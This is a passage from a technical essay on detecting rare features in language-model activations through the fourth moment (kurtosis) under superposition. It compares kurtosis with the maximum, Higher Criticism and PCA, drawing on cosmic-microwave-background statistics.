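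For each map, Jin and colleagues simulated random Gaussian fields with the same power spectrum, the counterpart of the covariance matrix, and used the kurtosis of those fields as the baseline for the map's kurtosis. This works for their problem because the simplest theories of the early universe predict a Gaussian background. For activations with a heavy-tailed background, the same procedure would find excess kurtosis even if the feature were absent. A better baseline is the kurtosis along w on tokens known to lack the feature, provided the background is the same on those tokens.

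## What does superposition do to the signal?

In superposition, much of the background along w is interference from other features. We can calculate σ from the number of these features and the size of their overlaps with w, instead of assuming a value for it.

### Interference from random directions

Suppose that a layer with d dimensions stores N independent features, all with magnitude a and activation rate p, and that their directions are random. The reading along the direction w₁ of feature 1 is

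x = f₁ + Σⱼ (w₁ᵀwⱼ)fⱼ, with j running from 2 to N.

The overlap w₁ᵀwⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, and a random direction favours no coordinate over another, so the squared overlap is 1/d on average. In a layer with d = 4,096, the example width used below, a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. Each of the other features adds about a²p/d to the variance along w₁, and together they add

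σ² ≈ a²pN/d.

The feature itself has a variance of about a²p, so its share of the total is λ = 1/(1 + N/d). If the interference is close to Gaussian, the dilution identity gives

κ ≈ (1/p) / (1 + N/d)².

The interference also has its own fourth cumulant. The fourth power of a random overlap averages about 3/d², so the N features add about 3N/d² times the fourth cumulant of a single feature. This multiplies κ by 1 + 3N/d², which is 1.07 for d = 4,096 and N/d = 100, and closer to 1 for smaller N.

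The table shows the result for p = 0.001 and d = 4,096.

| Features per dimension, N/d | Active count K | r | Variance the feature adds, relative to the interference | κ along the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 100% | 250 |
| 10 | 41 | 10 | 10% | 8 |
| 100 | 410 | 3.2 | 1% | 0.1 |

With one feature per dimension, the feature doubles the variance along its direction, and κ is a quarter of its value without the background. The row with ten features per dimension has the same r and p as the best example in the previous section. With a hundred features per dimension, the feature barely shows in either the variance or the fourth moment.

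The previous section derived a limit on how rare a visible feature can be by assuming a background of fixed size. If all N features become rarer together, the interference shrinks too, so r²p stays equal to d/N and κ grows as 1/p. With a hundred features per dimension, lowering every activation rate p from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ raises κ from 0.1 to about 10, while each feature still adds only 1% to the variance.

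### Why most directions look Gaussian

Along a random direction u, the reading consists entirely of small contributions from many features. Its variance is about a²pN/d and its fourth cumulant is about 3a⁴pN/d², so its excess kurtosis is

κ ≈ 3/(Np) = 3/K.

For K = 50 this is 0.06, even if each feature alone has an excess kurtosis of 1,000.

Sparse variables are far from Gaussian, but a superposition of many of them looks more Gaussian because of the central limit theorem, which states that a sum of many independent contributions approaches a Gaussian if none dominates. Elhage and colleagues mention this effect in a footnote about image generators whose internal variables are assumed to be Gaussian. They suggest that the assumption may force such a model to use superposition. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves a related lemma that densely mixing d independent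 variables shrinks their excess kurtosis by a factor of about d.

When features are sparse, how close the activations are to Gaussian depends on K, the average number of features active on a token, and not on the total number of features N. A layer with 100,000 features that are each active on one token in 100,000 has K = 1, and its excess kurtosis κ along a random direction is about 3, the same as for a Laplace distribution. On most tokens at most one feature is active, so too few terms are summed for the central limit theorem to make the distribution close to Gaussian.

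The factor of 3 arises because features overlap u by different amounts. If the overlaps were all equal, κ would be 1/K. Random overlaps are nearly Gaussian, so some features contribute much more than others. Half-normal magnitudes gave the same factor, c = 3.

### Why the covariance matrix is nearly even

Since the features are independent, their covariance matrices add:

C = a²p(1 − p) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

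Each term wᵢwᵢᵀ has trace 1, so the sum has trace N and its eigenvalues average N/d. If the directions are spread evenly enough, all the eigenvalues are equal and the sum is N/d times the identity matrix. The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary.

For example, the pentagon's five directions in two dimensions give 2.5 times the identity, and rotating the pentagon by any angle leaves C unchanged. Four directions at right angles with a slightly larger magnitude would give the same matrix, so C contains no information about where the features point or how many there are.

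A network has some reason to choose such an arrangement. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for the total squared overlap between N unit directions in d dimensions, N(N − d)/d. The minimum occurs exactly when the sum of the wᵢwᵢᵀ is N/d times the identity. The arrangement with the least total interference is thus also the one whose covariance matrix reveals least about the features. (It lowers the average interference variance per feature from a²pN/d to a²p(N/d − 1). This matters a great deal at N = d, where the directions can be perpendicular and κ returns to about 1/p, but very little at N/d = 100.)

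Random directions spread the variance less evenly. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, the eigenvalues of the sum range from about (√(N/d) − 1)² to (√(N/d) + 1)². With ten features per dimension, this range is 4.7 to 17.3, so the first principal component has almost four times the variance of the last. These differences come from chance crowding among thousands of directions, so a leading component is a mixture of many features. A single feature adds 1 in its own direction, which is small compared with this spread.

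The fourth cumulant distinguishes feature directions from random ones much better than the variance does. With ten features per dimension and d = 4,096, the variance along a feature's direction is about 10% higher than along a random one, while the fourth cumulant is nearly 140 times as large. The ratio of the fourth cumulants is about 1 + d²/(3N) for N features, so it stays large until N approaches d²/3, which is 5.6 million features at this width.

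In two dimensions this advantage can vanish. The fourth powers of the pentagon's five overlaps with a unit vector u add up to 15/8 for every u, so the fourth cumulant is also the same in every direction. The fifth cumulant is the lowest-order one that depends on the pentagon's orientation.

### One feature rarer than the rest

So far, all features have had the same activation rate. Now let one feature be active on a fraction p of the tokens, while the others have various rates that add up to an active count of K. The magnitudes are still equal. The interference has variance a²K/d, so

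r² ≈ d/K.

The ratio does not depend on the rare feature's own rate. This is the case of a fixed background from the previous section, where κ is approximately r⁴p if the feature adds little variance. Therefore

κ ≈ (d/K)² p,

and κ reaches 1 only if p exceeds about (K/d)².

For d = 4,096 and K = 50, r is about 9 and the limit is 0.00015, or 1.5 tokens in 10,000. At this rate the feature raises the variance along its direction by 1.2%. A feature active on one token in 1,000 has a κ of 5.7 and raises the variance by 8%. One active on one token in 100,000 has a κ of about 0.07, barely more than the 0.06 that interference alone produces.

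Doubling the active count K to 100 raises the limit fourfold, to 6 in 10,000, while doubling the width d at the same active count lowers it fourfold. Any background that does not come from features also raises the limit.

If there are too many features, none can be both rarer than average and visible. The average rate of the other features is K/N, which exceeds (K/d)² only if N is less than d²/K. In the example, that limit is about 336,000 features, or 82 per dimension. Above it, a feature with the average rate has a κ below 1, and a rarer feature has an even lower κ.

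### How trained networks depart from random directions

Training determines the feature directions, so they may not overlap the way random directions do. Assuming the same average overlap still seems reasonable, at least in small models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that in a toy model with many more features than dimensions, typical overlaps shrink as 1/√d and the mean squared overlaps match a theoretical bound well. It adds that important features may benefit from smaller overlaps than the rest, and that once there are too many features, some directions have to overlap more.

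But κ depends on more than the average. For independent features with the same magnitude and rate, the fourth cumulants and the variances both add, so along w₁

κ = κ_f · Σⱼ(w₁ᵀwⱼ)⁴ / [Σⱼ(w₁ᵀwⱼ)²]²,

where the sums include the feature itself, with an overlap of 1. For a given total squared overlap, κ is lowest if the overlap is spread thinly over many features and higher if it is concentrated in a few.

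**Opposite pairs and other small groups.** Two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, w and −w. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks used such pairs over a wide range of activation rates. They also found triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The groups were perpendicular to one another, so features in different groups did not interfere. The table applies the formula to these shapes at p = 0.001 and compares each with random directions in a wide layer with the same number of features per dimension.

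| Arrangement | Features per dimension | κ along a feature | κ with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 1.33 | 580 | 183 |
| Triangle | 1.5 | 498 | 159 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 498 | 111 |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 299 | 81 |

All four shapes raise κ by a factor of three to four and a half, but some of this excess kurtosis comes from neighbouring features. In an opposite pair, each feature contributes exactly half of the fourth cumulant along the shared axis, so a large κ shows that something rare happens along that axis but not which feature is responsible. Skewness doesn't distinguish the two features either, because their contributions to the third moment cancel, but the sign of an individual extreme reading does.

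These shapes may occur only in small models. Elhage and colleagues consider their geometric results "too elegant to be true" in some ways and think the results probably depend at least partly on the toy model.

Suppose a second feature of the same magnitude is active on exactly the same tokens as the first, and their directions overlap by o. Each active token then moves the reading by a(1 + o) instead of a. If the rest of the background dominates the variance, this multiplies κ by (1 + o)⁴. An overlap of 0.3 almost triples κ, and an overlap of −0.3 cuts it to about a quarter. If the two features were independent, either overlap would raise κ by less than 1%.

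Random overlaps between feature directions usually change a feature's effective magnitude only slightly. Even 20 other features active at the same time, with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, would typically change it by only 7%. The change is large only if training makes the directions of correlated features clearly aligned or opposed.

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features tended to be perpendicular when there were enough dimensions, which leaves κ along each feature unaffected. When there were too few, the features lay side by side, which raises κ. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes this side-by-side arrangement as constructive interference, meaning that the other features reinforce the signal. It finds that interference behaves like unstructured noise if features are sparse and only weakly correlated, the case described by the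 random-direction formulas.

Correlated features can also merge. When a toy network had room for only one of two correlated features, it represented their sum and discarded their difference. In an experiment with three such pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw no merging at activation rates below about 5%, and increasing merging at higher rates. After two features merge, κ can detect the pair but can't distinguish the individual features.

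For rare features, never being active together is almost the same as being independent. Two independent features with p = 0.001 are both active on only one token in a million, so preventing this overlap hardly changes any of the moments.

Two features with overlapping directions can dilute each other's excess kurtosis even if they are never active together. The background along w includes tokens on which only the other feature is active, and these still move the reading. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an "effective interference" that is zero for two such features, however much their directions overlap, so it does not measure this dilution. For features that are simply on or off, it weights the overlap by the probability that both are active.

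**A varying number of active features.** If features tend to be active in large groups, some tokens have many active features and others have few. On a token with n active features, the interference along a typical direction has a variance of about na²/d. Averaging over tokens gives a background with

κ_b ≈ 3 Var(n)/K².

For independent rare features, the variance of n is about K, which gives 3/K again. But if the standard deviation of n is half its mean, κ_b is 0.75 however large K is. Co-activation can thus prevent the background from becoming Gaussian. It also raises κ along every direction, including those that belong to no feature, so the κ of a weak feature is larger but less informative.

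A feature with twice the typical magnitude (the root mean square over active features) has four times the r², so the rate at which κ reaches 1 falls sixteenfold. In the example with K = 50, it falls from 1.5 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. A feature with half the typical magnitude needs a rate of about 2.4 in 1,000. A few very strong features can also dominate the interference, which makes weaker features harder to see by raising both σ and κ_b.

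A layer may also represent a rare feature less well than a common one. In a variant of their experiment with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues made the features equally important and varied the activation rate of one of them. As that feature became rarer, the other features' directions moved closer to its own. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution arranged the other four in two opposite pairs and did not represent the rare feature at all. Its magnitude in the layer is then zero, so no moment of the activations can reveal it. Larger networks may still represent a rare feature if it is important enough, but this experiment is a reason not to assume that it has the same magnitude and overlaps as a common one.

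### Kurtosis as a condition for sharing dimensions

The excess kurtosis of a feature also helps to determine whether a network stores it in superposition in the first place. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study this with a measure called capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives. If Wᵢ is the vector by which the network represents feature i, including its length, the capacity is

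Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and smaller if it overlaps with any of them. The capacities of all features add up to at most d. Shi and colleagues note that capacity is the same as the "feature dimensionality" of Elhage and colleagues, which is 3/4 for features arranged in a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon.

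For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Scherlis and colleagues show that the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between a feature and the reading along its direction. Cᵢ is therefore the feature's share of the reading's variance, λ in the dilution identity. With N equal features and d dimensions, the average capacity is at most d/N. Unless the overlaps are concentrated in a few neighbours, κ along an average feature is then at most about κ_f(d/N)².

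To find out how a network should distribute its capacity, Scherlis and colleagues analyse a model with a simple task. The correct output is Σᵢvᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ its importance. The model has to approximate this sum by squaring d linear combinations of the features and adding them up, plus a constant. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. If k is their kurtosis, E[xᵢ⁴], and the constant has its best value, the expected squared error is

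(k − 1) Σᵢ(|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from giving features the wrong weight, including leaving them out, and the second is the loss from overlap between features. When k is large, omitting a feature adds more loss than letting it overlap with others, so sharing dimensions lowers the total loss.

The exact condition is that a feature receives a fraction of a dimension if its importance satisfies

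2μ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < μ,

where μ is a threshold set by the total capacity available. More important features receive a whole dimension, and less important ones receive nothing. With k = 5, features share dimensions only within a twofold range of importance. With k = 1,000, the range is about 500-fold. At k = 3 it shrinks to nothing, and for k of 3 or less the best solution gives whole dimensions to the d most important features and ignores the rest.

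In this model, features share dimensions only if their excess kurtosis is positive (kurtosis above 3). A two-valued feature meets this condition if it is active less than 21% or more than 79% of the time. Positive excess kurtosis therefore makes a rare feature stand out in the fourth moment, but it also makes the feature worth storing in superposition, where interference from other features hides that fourth-moment signal.

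Elhage and colleagues note that the best solution of their purely linear model amounts to PCA and doesn't depend on how sparse the features are. The model's squared error involves only second moments, so kurtosis cannot affect it. A squaring nonlinearity brings fourth moments into the error, which creates the threshold.

The threshold result covers only one task and one activation function. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with other activation functions, and compared their task with the compression task of Elhage and colleagues. In every case, features shared dimensions when they were sparse enough, and otherwise mostly received whole dimensions or nothing. In the compression networks, features often had a capacity close to 1/2, presumably because pairs of features were represented in opposite directions. With six features in three dimensions, even features far more important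 than the others shared dimensions. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so a feature's overlaps are not limited to a few others.

Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold to another model without specifying the relevant moment, how the features are centred and what error the model minimises. They also note that the calculation describes the best solution, which training may not reach. In addition, k refers to the features themselves, not to readings from the layer. With a hundred features per dimension, the reading along the direction of a feature with an excess kurtosis of 995 has a κ of about 0.1, so a nearly Gaussian reading is no evidence that the features behind it are dense.

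## Is the fourth moment the best test along a known direction?

The values of κ calculated so far are for unlimited data. Suppose instead that we have only n inputs, and that we already know the direction w and have one reading along it for each input. Even if these readings are Gaussian, their sample excess kurtosis will be slightly above or below zero. Whether the fourth moment reveals the feature depends on how large its signal is compared with this sampling error, and other statistics may do better.

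### Signal and sampling error at each order

Particle physicists face the same problem when they estimate high cumulants of particle counts. Luo (2011), in *Error Estimation for Moments Analysis in Heavy Ion Collision Experiment*, derives the errors for n independent readings. For Gaussian data, the sample variance has a relative standard error of √(2/n), the skewness has a standard error of √(6/n), and the excess kurtosis has one of √(24/n). With a million readings these are 0.14%, 0.0024 and 0.0049. (Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so the errors for activations will be somewhat larger than the token count suggests.)

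With a million inputs, the 1% increase in variance in the earlier example (r = 10, p = 10⁻⁴) is 7 standard errors, and the κ of 0.98 is 200 standard errors.

To compare all orders at once, it helps to replace the powers of x with Hermite polynomials. Measure x in units of σ, from the mean of the background. The first four are

He₁ = x, He₂ = x² − 1, He₃ = x³ − 3x, He₄ = x⁴ − 6x² + 3.

For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, each of these averages to zero, and the average of Heₘ² is m!, a standard property that *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) uses in its proofs. If the Gaussian has mean r instead, the average of Heₘ is exactly rᵐ, an identity that appears in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019). A fraction p of the readings come from the shifted Gaussian, so the feature raises the average of Heₘ over all readings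 from 0 to p·rᵐ. The standard error of that average is √(m!/n) if the data contain no feature. The signal, measured in standard errors, is therefore

p · rᵐ · √(n/m!).

This assumes a Gaussian background whose mean and variance we know. At the fourth order we can estimate both from the sample and lose almost nothing, because the sample excess kurtosis κ is nearly the average of He₄. A small change in the sample variance enters κ with a factor of −6, which is the coefficient of x² in He₄. This x² term also halves the standard error, from √(96/n) for the average fourth power to √(24/n), because it removes the part of the random variation that comes from the sample variance.

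The table gives the signal for p = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10⁶.

| Order m | r = 1.5 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 2 (variance) | 0.16 | 0.64 | 7.1 |
| 3 (skewness) | 0.14 | 1.1 | 41 |
| 4 (excess kurtosis) | 0.10 | 1.7 | 204 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.7 | 3,727 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 49,801 |

Going from order m − 1 to order m multiplies the signal by r/√m. The fourth moment therefore beats the third if r is above 2, and it beats the variance if r is above about 1.9 (r² > √12). Neither threshold depends on the activation rate or the amount of data. If a feature takes positive and negative values equally often, the odd orders give no signal, and only the comparison with the variance matters.

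These figures compare the signal with the scatter of data that lack the feature. Samples with the feature scatter more, because the number of active tokens also varies. If 100 active tokens are expected, the standard deviation of that number is 10, and the 204 in the table would typically vary by about 22 either way. That variation doesn't matter for a signal this large, but it does when only a handful of tokens are active.

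### Why the variance needs a baseline

The feature with r = 10 would also show in the variance, which it raises by 1%, or seven standard errors. Second moments therefore contain a trace of a rare feature, but recognising it requires knowing the normal variance along w to much better than 1%. A reference sample of a million tokens known to lack the feature would be enough, because the two sample variances would then differ by about five standard errors.

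But the two samples would also have to match in everything else that affects the variance. If one contains more computer code or longer passages than the other, the background variance could easily differ by several percent, and collecting more data would not help, because the difference is not a sampling error. The excess kurtosis of a Gaussian background is zero whatever its variance, so a test using the fourth moment needs no reference sample.

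This advantage depends on the background being Gaussian. Even a slightly uneven background, with variance 0.9 on half of the tokens and 1.1 on the other half, has an excess kurtosis of 0.03, which is six standard errors above zero with a million readings. A κ of 0.98 would still be convincing evidence of a sparse feature, because it is more than thirty times as large, but a κ of 0.03 would not be, however many standard errors it is above zero, because the background alone could produce it.

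### Why stop at four?

According to the table, the eighth moment is an even better test than the fourth for a strong feature. The signal keeps growing with the order m until m is about r², or 100 for r = 10, but there are several reasons not to use moments of such high order.

When a feature is strong, other tests can improve little on the fourth moment. At r = 10, each active token adds about 2 standard errors to the excess kurtosis of a million readings, so a few active tokens are enough to detect it. If the sample contains no active tokens, no statistic of any order can detect the feature.

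Higher orders also make the result depend on fewer readings. If one of a million Gaussian readings is replaced with a value 100 standard deviations from the mean, the variance rises from 1 to 1.01 and the fourth moment from 3 to 103. κ becomes 103/1.01² − 3, or about 98, which is 20,000 standard errors. A hundred active tokens at r = 10 raise the variance by the same 1% but give a κ of only 0.98. A data error or an oddly processed token could therefore outweigh a real feature, and language models do have a few tokens with extremely large activations.

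The fourth moment is sensitive to such readings, but higher moments are far more sensitive. One 15σ reading among a million adds about 10 standard errors at the fourth order, 420 at the sixth and 12,800 at the eighth. A simple precaution is to remove the largest reading and recalculate κ, which falls to about zero if a lone outlier produced it, but by only two or three percent if it came from a hundred active tokens at r = 10.

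For weak signals, tests based on higher-order cumulants are worse even in theory. Luo tests the error formulas on the difference between two independent counts with means of 4.11 and 2.99, which resemble the numbers of protons and antiprotons in a gold–gold collision. Each particle changes the difference by one unit, only 0.38 standard deviations, so the distribution is close to Gaussian. The ratios of the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants to the second are exactly 1. With 30 million collisions, the Gaussian error formulas give a standard error of about 0.006 for the fourth-order ratio, 0.25 for the sixth and 13 for the eighth.

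Finally, a high moment may be infinite. If the probability of a reading beyond x falls off as x^(−α), where α is the tail index, every moment of order α or above is infinite. The average over a finite sample is still finite, but it keeps growing as data are added. Jin and colleagues observed this in simulated maps of cosmic strings. The average eighth power was typically about 188,000 in random subsamples containing a sixteenth of the data, and 424,000 in the full set of 59,536 values. The average fourth power rose only from 27.8 to 30.1. They concluded that the first six moments are probably finite and the seventh and eighth infinite.

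### When kurtosis is optimal

The sampling error of a measured fourth moment depends on the eighth moment. The eighth moment also determines whether kurtosis is the best available test in the theory that Jin and colleagues use to look for faint non-Gaussian signals in the cosmic microwave background.

In their model, each reading is

x = √(1 − λ) · z + √λ · v,

where z is Gaussian, v comes from an unknown symmetric distribution, and both have variance 1. As in the dilution identity, λ is the non-Gaussian share of the variance. The total variance is always 1, and symmetry removes the odd moments, so the fourth is the lowest moment that can show whether v is present. The yardstick is the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the signal. No test is more powerful, but it requires knowing λ and the distribution of v.

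By the dilution identity, the excess kurtosis is λ² times that of v. The standard error of the estimate is √(24/n), so kurtosis detects the signal only if λ is well above n^(−1/4), which is about 3% for a million readings. The largest of n Gaussian readings is about √(2 log n), while the largest contribution from v is about √λ · n^(1/α), so the maximum can reveal a share λ down to roughly n^(−2/α). For a million readings, this is 1% if α = 6 and 10% if α = 12.

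The two limits coincide at α = 8. If v has a finite eighth moment, kurtosis is asymptotically optimal, meaning it detects signals as faint as the likelihood ratio test can for very large n. If v has a power-law tail with an infinite eighth moment, the maximum is optimal instead, and it reliably detects some signals on which kurtosis fails completely.

A feature whose magnitude has an upper limit has finite moments of every order, but that isn't enough to show that kurtosis is the best test when the feature is rare. The theorem keeps the distribution of v fixed while n grows, so the number of active tokens in the sample grows without limit. We need to know what happens when there are only ten or a hundred active tokens.

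### When only a few tokens are active

A feature with r = 6 that is active on ten of a million inputs shifts the fourth moment by 10⁻⁵ · 6⁴ · √(10⁶/24), or about 2.6, standard errors. This is weak evidence, and a slightly uneven background could also produce the excess kurtosis of 0.013. The largest readings show the feature more clearly. The largest of a million Gaussian readings is usually a little below 5, and fewer than one in a hundred samples of this size contains a reading above 6. With the feature present, about five readings exceed 6, and the largest is typically near 7.5.

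The next table shows how strong a feature must be for each test to detect it 90% of the time, given a million inputs and a 5% false alarm rate on Gaussian samples. It assumes a Gaussian background of known variance.

| Active tokens in a million | r needed by the maximum | r needed by excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The maximum is a much better test than kurtosis for very rare features, but kurtosis is better once the feature is active on more than about 150 tokens. Kurtosis overtakes the maximum because the fourth moment adds up a small contribution from every active token, while the maximum depends on a single reading.

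### Higher Criticism

A test between these two extremes would count all unusually large readings without giving the largest so much weight. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops such a test from a remark by the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by subtracting the expected fraction of significant results from the observed fraction and dividing the difference by its standard error.

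Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level α and take the largest result:

HC = max over α of √n · [(fraction significant at α) − α] / √(α(1 − α)).

A reading along w is "significant at α" if it exceeds the value that a fraction α of Gaussian readings exceed. In the example with ten active tokens, one Gaussian reading in a million exceeds 4.75, while about nine of the ten active readings do. The sample has about ten readings above 4.75 instead of the one expected, which gives a score of about 9.

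Suppose instead that 1,000 tokens are active at r = 2. Their largest reading is typically around 5.2, barely above the largest background reading, so the maximum is unreliable. Counting readings above 2, where the active ones are centred, gives a score of 3.2. Counting those above 4 gives a higher score of 4.0, even though only 23 active tokens exceed that threshold, because only 32 background readings do. The best threshold is near 3.3, with a score of about 4.4. Donoho and Jin prove that for weak signals and very large n, the most informative threshold is twice the signal's strength.

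They also locate the limit of what any test can detect. Their model is the one used here for a single feature, with n^(−β) as the activation rate and √(2s log n) as r. Detection is possible if

s > β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and s > (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1,

and impossible below these values. Higher Criticism succeeds wherever detection is possible, without knowing β or s. The maximum does equally well for β of 3/4 or more, but not for smaller β. In a million inputs, β = 1/2 corresponds to 1,000 active tokens and β = 3/4 to 32, where the limit is at r = 2.6. Higher Criticism also keeps its optimality if the active readings have a different variance from the background, a result by Cai, Jeng and Jin that *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) cites. This is closer to a feature whose magnitude varies from token to token.

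Cayón, Jin and Treaster conclude in *Higher Criticism Statistic* that tests based on moments generally have no power in this sparse setting. This is true in the limit but can mislead at realistic sample sizes. The signal in the fourth moment, measured in standard errors, is n^(1/2 − β) · (2s log n)²/√24. The first factor shrinks to zero as n grows when β is above 1/2, but the second is 156 for n = 10⁶ and s = 1. At β = 0.6, which means 251 active tokens at r = 5.3, the signal is still 39 standard errors.

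The scores are not directly comparable either, because Higher Criticism takes the largest of many scores and so is often above 2.5 even for Gaussian data. By the approximation that Jin and colleagues use, it reaches 4.4 or more in about one in 70 samples of a million Gaussian readings. For the feature with 1,000 active tokens at r = 2, the excess kurtosis is 3.3 standard errors above zero, which happens in only about one in 2,000 Gaussian samples. So the moment test seems at least competitive here.

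### The simulations

Jin and colleagues ran all three tests on simulated sky maps, using wavelet and curvelet coefficients rather than the temperatures themselves. Wavelet coefficients measure how strongly an image varies at a given place and scale, and curvelet coefficients respond to elongated shapes.

For the finest wavelet scale, they estimated a tail index of 6.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9. This is below 8, so in theory the maximum should be the better test. They mixed the string coefficients with fresh Gaussian noise at shares λ from 0 to 10%, repeated this 500 times, and counted how often each test gave a p-value of at most 0.05. Kurtosis did slightly better than the maximum, contrary to the theory.

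Their explanation is that 59,536 coefficients are too few for the theory to apply. The theory treats the signal's excess kurtosis as a constant that becomes negligible beside powers of n, but here it was 27.08, about n^0.3. The largest string coefficient was 17.48, and it stands out only if √λ · 17.48 exceeds √(2 log n) ≈ 4.7. This requires a share λ of at least 7.2%. With the same numbers, kurtosis reaches three standard errors at a share of 4.7%.

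In a larger experiment with complete maps, they looked for the smallest share of strings that each test could detect at 95% confidence.

| Coefficients | Excess kurtosis | Higher Criticism | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet, scale 2, horizontal | 8.0% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| Wavelet, scale 2, vertical | 7.0% | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| Wavelet, scale 2, diagonal | 2.2% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Curvelet, scale 1, band 1 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
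| Curvelet, scale 1, band 2 | 13.6% | 16.9% | not detected |
| Curvelet, scale 2, band 1 | 11.4% | 14.3% | not detected |

On the finest wavelet scale the three tests tied, at 0.4% or 0.7%. These are the first two steps in the grid of shares tried, so a finer grid might have separated the tests. A repeat of the comparison used a different signal, the distortion caused by moving clusters of galaxies. Kurtosis again did best or tied for best, and the maximum detected the signal in only two of the six bands where the others did.

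The curvelet results are more surprising, because the coefficients of the simulated strings did not form the sparse mixture for which Higher Criticism is optimal. Their absolute values, raised to the power 0.815, followed an exponential distribution, which implies an excess kurtosis of about 7, spread over many coefficients of all sizes. A thin filament in an image should instead give about n^(1/4) large curvelet coefficients of similar size out of n, with the rest close to zero, which is β = 3/4. A test image of a single bar did look like this. Jin and colleagues suggest that the string maps also contain point-like features, and filaments of many lengths and contrasts.

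The better test for a feature in a language model therefore depends on how its magnitude varies and how many active tokens the sample contains. Higher Criticism or the maximum works better when the magnitude is fixed and there are a few dozen active tokens. When there are hundreds of active tokens, or the magnitude varies strongly, it is hard to find a better test than kurtosis.

Higher Criticism can also identify which readings cause a deviation. Cayón and colleagues applied it to the first year of data from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the microwave background, and compared the result with 5,000 Gaussian simulations. At a wavelet scale of 5 degrees, both Higher Criticism and the maximum were higher for the real map than for 99.46% of the simulations. They used Higher Criticism to trace the excess to 490 pixels around a known cold spot, and removing the ring these pixels formed left no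 prominent deviation. The evidence is weakened by their having examined 15 scales. If the scales were independent, at least one would reach this level by chance about 8% of the time. They consider Higher Criticism better than kurtosis in that it can locate the source. Along a known direction this advantage is small, because one can inspect the tokens with the largest readings.

### What the alternatives assume about the background

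Both Higher Criticism and the maximum depend on the background's distribution. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that Donoho and Jin's procedure assumes this distribution is known. If the assumed σ is 1% too small, a million Gaussian readings give a Higher Criticism score of about 7 at a threshold of 2. The variance has the same baseline problem, but here estimating σ from the same sample largely removes it.

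The shape of the background is harder to deal with. If it has a Laplace distribution, the largest of a million readings is typically more than nine standard deviations from the mean, further out than ten active tokens at r = 6 would be. Its excess kurtosis of 3 would also be far larger than the feature's contribution of 0.013. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews work by Arias-Castro and Wang, who developed tests for a background that is unknown but symmetric. Under that assumption, each tail serves as the baseline for the other, and a feature that only pushes readings upwards produces more large positive readings than large negative ones. This comparison would miss a feature that pushes equally often in both directions.

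## Can the feature's direction be found when it is not known?

The tests in the previous section measure each input's activation along the feature's direction, w. If w is unknown, we have to search for it in a d-dimensional space, and in any finite sample some directions look unusual by chance. A feature that is obvious along w can therefore be impossible to find without knowing w in advance.

### The variance threshold for PCA

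The easiest case for PCA is a Gaussian background with the same variance in every direction. The feature multiplies the variance along w by about 1 + r²p, so with unlimited data w would be the first principal component. But in a finite sample, even pure noise has more variance in some directions than in others. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the sample variances along its principal components range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² times the true variance.

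With d = 4,096 and a million inputs, √(d/n) is 0.064 and the range is 0.88 to 1.13. The sample variance along a direction chosen in advance is typically off by 0.14%, but along the direction where the sample variance is largest, it exceeds the true value by 13%.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed in 2005 that extra variance along one direction separates from the noise only above a threshold, which here is

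r²p > √(d/n).

Below this threshold, the first principal component is almost perpendicular to w. A feature with r = 10 and p = 10⁻³ has r²p = 0.1, which is above the threshold. With p = 10⁻⁴, r²p is 0.01, which is below it, even though the increase in variance along w would be seven standard errors if the direction were known. Reaching the threshold takes d/(r²p)² inputs, which is 410,000 for the first feature and 41 million for the second.

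When a feature is just above the threshold, the first principal component gives only a rough estimate of its direction. With s = r²p, the squared cosine of the angle between w and this component is about (1 − d/(ns²))/(1 + d/(ns)). For the feature with p = 10⁻³ this is 0.57, which corresponds to an angle of 41°.

An uneven background is worse for PCA because more data may not help. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the feature turned the first principal component by only 0.23°. That calculation used the exact covariance matrix, so w would not be close to a principal component even with unlimited data.

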